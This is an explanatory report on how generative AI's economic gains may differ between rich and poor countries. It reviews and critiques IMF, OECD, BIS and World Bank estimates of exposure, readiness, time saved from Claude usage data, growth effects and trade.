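### Job mix, readiness, access, trade and offshore work

Generative AI mostly speeds up office and professional work, and poorer countries have less of such work. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) cites IMF estimates that up to 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 42 per cent in emerging markets and 26 per cent in low-income countries. A country with few exposed jobs has less to gain, but also fewer workers whom AI could displace.

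Countries also differ in how ready they are to use AI. The usual measure is the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines digital infrastructure, skills and labour market policy, innovation and openness to trade, and regulation. The United States scores 0.77, India 0.49 and Nigeria 0.34. One basic barrier is lack of internet access, which affects 2.2 billion people according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (April 2026).

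Even a country with good schools and fast internet may be unable to buy advanced chips because of export controls. Models that anyone can download, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, partly make up for this.

Trade can spread the gains from AI or concentrate them. If AI makes American software cheaper, a Kenyan firm that buys it benefits even if it doesn't use AI itself. But if AI also lowers the world price of something Kenya sells, Kenya loses export income.

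The most direct threat to poorer countries is the loss of offshore work. Companies in rich countries pay people in India or the Philippines to answer calls and process forms, and AI could do much of this work. Economists raised a similar concern about robots. Cerutti and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Alonso and co-authors in which better robots benefit advanced economies but can reduce GDP in developing ones, especially when robots replace unskilled workers.

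*Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that provide some early evidence of AI's negative effects on call centres and other outsourced office work in India and the Philippines. It adds that firms often wait for clear productivity gains before reorganising work, so further losses may come gradually.

### The value of time saved in each country

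Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper, estimated how much working time AI saves in each country and what that time is worth. They used five releases of Anthropic's records of Claude use, each with about a million conversations, from January 2025 to February 2026. The records include a breakdown by country from August 2025. Anthropic's classifier matches each conversation to a task from an American list of occupations, and the value of the time saved on a task is:

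yearly value = conversations per week × hours saved per conversation × hourly wage × 52

In February 2026, 4.3 per cent of conversations concerned changes to existing software. Fan and Nguyen assume 800 million AI conversations a week across all providers, so about 34 million involved this task. The work takes an estimated 3.54 hours without AI and 0.30 with it, a saving of 3.24 hours per conversation. At $50.89 an hour, a typical American wage for computer work, the time saved is worth $5.6 billion a week, or $293 billion a year.

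When Fan and Nguyen used each country's own wages and included all tasks, the total for 86 countries came to $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 per cent of their combined GDP. High-income countries accounted for 96 per cent of the total.

| Country group | Value of time saved, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| High-income | 4.2% |
| Middle-income | 0.6% |
| Low-income | 0.1% |

These differences arise mainly because AI saves more hours per person in rich countries. Low wages matter less because a country with low wages also has a low GDP. If a rich country produces $60,000 per person and AI saves 60 hours per person a year, at $40 an hour, the saving is $2,400, or 4 per cent of GDP. If a poor country produces $1,200 per person and AI saves one hour, worth $1.20, the saving is 0.1 per cent.

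The $2.7 trillion total is only a rough estimate. Anthropic does not publish its number of users, so Fan and Nguyen started from an outside estimate of 18.9 million a month. They assumed that half of these users use Claude on any given day and have three conversations each, which makes about 200 million conversations a week. They also assumed Claude has a quarter of the market for professional use. Other values for these assumptions give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. The central value of that range is $2.9 trillion, so the equivalent range around $2.7 trillion is about $1.4 trillion to $5.6 trillion.

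Another weakness is that the hours saved are Claude's own estimates. Fan and Nguyen repeated the calculation with the pessimistic and optimistic ends of the confidence intervals and got totals of $2.5 trillion and $2.9 trillion. But the confidence intervals do not account for the possibility that the estimates are consistently too high. If people need only half the estimated time to change software without AI, the saving per conversation drops from 3.24 hours to 1.47.

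The records also show what a conversation is about but not who is having it, so a student who asks for help with coursework may be counted as saving a teacher about 2.5 hours of paid work. An hour saved adds to output only if the worker uses it productively, so Fan and Nguyen do not present their figure as an effect on GDP.

These problems mostly affect the size of the total. Reliance on a single provider is more serious for the comparison between countries. Fan and Nguyen in effect assume that users of other AI systems are spread across countries in the same way as users of Claude on the web. Anthropic does not operate in China, so the data leave out by far the largest emerging economy. ChatGPT's users may also be spread more widely than Claude's. Middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report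 2026* (2026). The figure of 0.6 per cent for middle-income countries could therefore be much too low.

Differences in how much AI use Claude's records capture are unlikely to explain the whole gap for low-income countries. Even if the records captured only a fifth of AI use there and all of it in high-income countries, the saving in low-income countries would be 0.5 per cent of GDP, about an eighth of the high-income figure. ChatGPT use also appears to be very low there. The World Bank reported in April 2026 that low-income countries accounted for less than 1 per cent of it.

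### Which occupations save the time

Fan and Nguyen also measured whether AI saves time mainly in well-paid or badly paid occupations. They sorted each country's workers into nine broad occupation groups and ranked the groups by average wage. Their AI concentration index can be written as:

index = 2 × average position of the groups in the wage ranking − 1

A group's position is the fraction of the workforce ranked below the group's midpoint, so it is close to 0 for the worst-paid group and close to 1 for the best-paid. The average weights each group by its share of the time saved multiplied by its share of employment. The index is positive if AI saves time mainly in well-paid occupations and negative if mainly in badly paid ones. The table gives the American figures for February 2026.

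| Occupation group, lowest-paid first | Share of workers | Share of time saved | Position | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary occupations | 10.5% | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.0% |
| Service and sales | 14.6% | 4.1% | 0.18 | 2.8% |
| Skilled agriculture | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.25 | 0.0% |
| Clerical support | 8.3% | 5.4% | 0.30 | 2.1% |
| Machine operators | 5.7% | 0.6% | 0.37 | 0.2% |
| Craft and trade | 8.2% | 0.3% | 0.44 | 0.1% |
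| Technicians | 17.4% | 0.0% | 0.56 | 0.0% |
| Professionals | 23.2% | 83.6% | 0.77 | 91.6% |
| Managers | 11.7% | 5.7% | 0.94 | 3.1% |

The average position is 0.745, so the index is 0.49. In Tanzania the index is 0.98. Fan and Nguyen conclude that the gains are spread fairly broadly in rich countries, while in developing economies a small group of professionals gets nearly all of them.

But most of this difference comes from the share of a country's workers who are professionals. If professionals had accounted for all the time saved in America, the index would be 0.53, only slightly above the actual 0.49. In a country where professionals make up 4 per cent of workers and better-paid managers another 1 per cent, the same pattern gives an index of 0.94. A high index in a poor country therefore does mean that only a small part of the workforce benefits directly, but not that American cleaners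 or drivers use AI much more than Tanzanian ones.

Fan and Nguyen describe the index as proportional to the area between a curve and a diagonal, like a Gini coefficient, but their formula counts each group's employment once too often. The area gives 0.44 for the United States. The difference between the formula and the area could be much larger in a poor country. Suppose professionals are 4 per cent of workers, with a position of 0.97 and 90 per cent of the time saved, and service workers are 30 per cent, with a position of 0.60 and the remaining 10 per cent. The formula gives an index of 0.60, while the area gives 0.87. The published index can therefore fall sharply when a large occupation group in a poor country starts to use AI even a little.

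Anthropic's privacy rules distort the index in the other direction, because Anthropic does not report a task for a country if it appears too few times in that country's data. Suppose the minimum is 15 and a small country has 1,000 conversations. Ten software tasks have 40 conversations each, and 200 other tasks have three each. Only the software tasks appear in the data, so professionals seem to be the only users. In the actual data for February 2026, 29 per cent of the conversations in the countries studied have no task reported at country level, mostly because of this rule. Fan and Nguyen assume that these conversations resemble the others, which is doubtful because the rule removes the rarer tasks.

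The same rule makes the trend uncertain. The index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 over the following three months. Fan and Nguyen interpret these declines as AI spreading from software into education, sales and office work. That is plausible, since computer work's share of conversations also fell by 4.9 percentage points in the worldwide data, where suppression matters much less. But the index can also fall because a country's use of Claude grows enough for more tasks to pass the minimum. In about a quarter of the countries with full data, the index stayed the same because every reported conversation belonged to a single occupation group.

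The index fell faster in countries where English is an official language. Fan and Nguyen suggest that AI models contain more information about these countries' laws, textbooks and business documents, which makes them useful in more occupations there. The effect is tiny, about 0.004 points every three months.

### Growth in the year after ChatGPT's release

Time savings should eventually appear in growth figures. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, looked for them in 16 industries in 56 economies between 2022 and 2023. A simple comparison of rich and poor countries would not work, because their growth differs for many reasons unrelated to AI. Gambacorta and colleagues instead tested whether industries exposed to AI did especially well in countries that were ready for it:

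growth = b × readiness × exposure + c × industry's share in 2022 + country effect + industry effect + error

Readiness is measured by the IMF's index, and exposure is measured from American data. Suppose finance grows by 5 per cent and transport by 2 per cent in a well-prepared country, while finance grows by 4 per cent and transport by 3 per cent in a badly prepared one. Finance, the exposed industry, grows faster than transport by 3 percentage points in the first country and by 1 point in the second. The coefficient b depends on this difference of 2 points, regardless of which country grew faster overall.

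The actual estimate is about the same size. The growth gap between highly exposed and barely exposed industries was about 2 percentage points larger when readiness was one standard deviation higher. The result hardly changed when Gambacorta and colleagues controlled for industrial robots.

AI probably did not cause all of this. The data cover only ChatGPT's first year, when few firms had built it into their work. Readiness is also very closely related to income (the correlation between the index and the logarithm of GDP per person is 0.90 in Fan and Nguyen's data), so anything that helped finance or information services in rich countries in 2023 would look like an effect of AI. Higher interest rates, for example, may have raised banks' earnings more in some countries than in others. Repeating the regression for years before ChatGPT would show whether the pattern is new, but the paper reports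 no such test.

Gambacorta and colleagues then used the estimate to calculate how much the same improvement in readiness would add to growth in each country, given its mix of industries. Cambodia had the smallest gain. The average gain was about 0.6 percentage points larger than Cambodia's in advanced economies and about 0.4 points larger in emerging ones. Luxembourg and Hong Kong had the largest gains because of their financial sectors.

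This difference of 0.2 points reflects only the mix of industries. It leaves out the existing gap in readiness, because the calculation assumes the same improvement in readiness for every country. The size of the total effect is also unknown, because the regression compares industries and does not measure how much AI added to a country's growth. Taken literally, the estimates imply that one standard deviation more readiness adds 16.5 percentage points to growth even in an industry with little exposure, which is not credible.

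### Forecasts based on readiness

Cerutti and colleagues used an IMF model of the world economy to forecast how much AI might raise GDP over ten years. They did not estimate the productivity gains in each region from data. Instead, they scaled down an assumed American gain:

region's productivity gain = US gain × (readiness × exposure) / (US readiness × US exposure) × access

Exposure is the share of workers in highly exposed occupations. In services that countries rarely trade, such as schools and shops, it is 0.67 in the United States and 0.47 in low-income countries. Readiness is 0.77 in the United States and 0.35 in low-income countries. Under the formula, the productivity gain of low-income countries in these services is 32 per cent of the American gain, or (0.35 × 0.47) / (0.77 × 0.67). In farming, mining and most manufacturing, it is 18 per cent of the American gain.

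In their main forecasts, Cerutti and colleagues set access to 1 for every country. The model then calculates how firms invest, what countries trade and how much GDP rises. They tried a large American productivity gain of 4.3 per cent over ten years and a small one of 1.5 per cent.

| Region | Readiness | GDP after ten years, large gain | GDP after ten years, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | +5.4% | +1.8% |
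| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | +4.7% | +1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 0.68 | +4.4% | +1.5% |
| China | 0.64 | +3.5% | +1.2% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | +3.2% | +1.1% |
| Emerging markets in Asia, with Russia | 0.50 | +3.0% | +1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.35 | +2.7% | +0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 0.35 | +2.2% | +0.7% |

The low-income group contains only eight countries, including Nigeria and Bangladesh. Many of the world's poorest countries are in the last row, and Cerutti and colleagues assigned that row the same readiness and exposure as the low-income group.

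The American gain is twice that of low-income countries, but the income gap would not widen dramatically. If GDP rises by 5.4 per cent in the United States and 2.7 per cent in a low-income country, the ratio of American GDP to the other country's grows by 2.6 per cent over ten years. The low-income country could offset this by growing about a quarter of a percentage point a year faster for other reasons. In the model, rich countries' currencies also weaken somewhat in real terms, which would slightly reduce the gap in dollars.

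In a further scenario, Cerutti and colleagues halved access to AI in low-income countries and in emerging markets other than China. These economies lost about one percentage point of GDP on average, and the American gain became more than three times that of low-income countries. In another scenario, they raised each emerging or low-income country's readiness to that of the best-prepared country in its group, and the gap narrowed but did not close. This change raised the readiness index for low-income countries from 0.38 to 0.48 and their assumed productivity gain by about a quarter.

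Under the formula, a country with low readiness and low exposure starts with a small productivity gain, which almost guarantees the direction of these results. The forecasts are therefore useful for judging how much the gap might widen, but are not independent evidence that it will. The model also leaves out foreign ownership, which could widen the gap further by sending profits from poorer countries to the owners of AI companies abroad, as happens in Wossnig's model.

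Gambacorta and colleagues describe a similar simulation in their 2026 bulletin. If AI raises American productivity by 0.5 per cent a year for a decade, GDP rises by over 2 percentage points more in advanced economies than in emerging ones. The difference falls below 1 point if countries close half of their readiness gap with the United States. The two forecasts are similar partly because both use the same index.

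The World Trade Organization's longer-term forecast, reported by the business magazine Entrepreneur India, runs to 2040. If present technological divides persist, AI would by then have raised incomes by 14 per cent in high-income countries, 11 per cent in middle-income countries and 8 per cent in low-income countries.

### What trade adds

A country's gain also depends on what AI does to the prices of its imports and exports. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, built this into a model of 76 economies, developed at the OECD and Harvard University, and published results for OECD and G20 members. They began with the gain in each industry:

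productivity gain = 30% × share of tasks exposed × rise in the share of firms that use AI

The 30 per cent productivity gain is an average from trials with individual workers. If half of an industry's tasks are exposed and AI use rises by 40 percentage points over ten years, the industry's productivity increases by 6 per cent, compared with 0.75 per cent if use rises by only 5 points. In the central forecast, AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did, and countries that use more AI today stay ahead for the whole decade.

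In this forecast, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person. The United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top, and Mexico and Colombia near the bottom. Filippucci and colleagues find that differences in AI use matter more than differences in the mix of industries. If every country used AI as much as the United States, AI would add about 0.7 points a year to productivity growth in the countries that gain least, instead of about 0.1.

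The forecast is therefore only as accurate as its adoption figures. For the many countries without comparable surveys, Filippucci and colleagues predicted adoption from internet infrastructure, skills and innovation. For India, this method suggests that 0.04 per cent of firms use AI intensively in their core business. Less formal international surveys suggest that use in India and China is about 50 per cent above the American level, which would mean about 9.3 per cent. With the higher figure, AI adds 0.4 to 1 percentage point to annual income growth in the two countries, depending on the scenario, which is similar to the gains in the richest economies. More than a third of the world's people live in India and China, so this uncertainty could decide whether AI widens or narrows income gaps among most of humanity.

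Trade passes part of the gain on to countries that use little AI. Cheaper imports account for up to half of the total gain in some central and eastern European countries, and for even more in some Latin American ones. To test whether a country could rely on trade alone, Filippucci and colleagues repeated the simulation for each country, assuming it used no AI while all others did. The gain in the median OECD country was then only about 0.03 percentage points a year, because AI also lowered the prices of the country's exports.

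Suppose a country sells 100 units of back-office services at a price of 1 each and spends the money on 100 units of software. AI abroad then reduces the price of software by 10 per cent and that of back-office services by 8 per cent. The country now earns 92, which buys 102 units of software. If its export price had stayed the same, it could have bought 111. If foreign competitors also take 5 per cent of its customers, it earns 87.4 and can buy only 97 units, fewer than the original 100.

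Poorer countries may also learn to use AI from foreign suppliers. When Filippucci and colleagues assumed that such learning was as strong as past research on patents suggests, the learning made little difference. When they assumed an effect about six times as strong, Mexico's gain tripled because of its close trade links with the United States. No direct evidence yet shows which assumption is closer to the truth.

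The published results leave out nearly all of the world's poorest countries. They also do not account for the possibility that firms may use AI to bring customer service back from abroad, which could hurt countries such as the Philippines. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper on low-income and lower-middle-income countries, suggests that these countries may benefit less because they have few of the knowledge-intensive services where AI helps most. Weak digital infrastructure, low education levels and limited finance also hold back their use of AI.

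### The case for catching up

The World Bank is more hopeful. *World Development Report 2026* points out that new technologies now reach poorer countries much sooner than they used to. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. These countries also do not have to pay for the development of AI. They can adapt existing models to local languages and needs, and offer what the World Bank calls "small AI", cheap tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones.

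The main argument is that poor countries lack experts. An AI system that helps with diagnosis saves each doctor some time in a city with many doctors, but in a district with one nurse and no doctor, it may allow patients to get a diagnosis they would not otherwise have had. The World Bank reports that AI already helps with medical screening, lesson preparation and weather forecasts for farmers.

Fan and Nguyen's estimates would miss most of these benefits. They value the time AI saves at the wage for the task, which is a poor measure of the value of a diagnosis that nobody could provide before. They also count only conversations on Claude's website, so they leave out a farmer who receives an AI weather forecast by text message. People in low-income countries probably still use AI very little, but the benefit per hour of use could be larger than these wage-based estimates.

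However, the World Bank's own estimates do not imply that poorer countries will catch up. According to The National (2026), the report estimates that AI could make jobs 16.2 per cent more productive in developing countries and 18.7 per cent in advanced economies. This gap is much smaller than in the other forecasts, but it still favours rich countries. If both groups achieved these gains in full, rich countries' productivity relative to developing countries' would rise by about 2 per cent. To catch up, developing countries would need larger potential percentage gains than rich ones, or would need to achieve a larger share of their potential. So far, the usage records suggest that they achieve a smaller share.

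Cheap tools may also do more for middle-income countries than for the poorest. Middle-income countries took up ChatGPT quickly, and some of them, such as Malaysia, have fairly high readiness scores. The World Bank acknowledges that AI works best with reliable infrastructure, good schools, strong institutions and data in local languages, all of which developing countries often lack. A few companies in a few economies control the most advanced models and the chips and data centres that run them, so countries that build services on these models depend on foreign suppliers. In *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the press release for the report, the World Bank warns that AI could widen gaps between countries unless governments act to prevent it.
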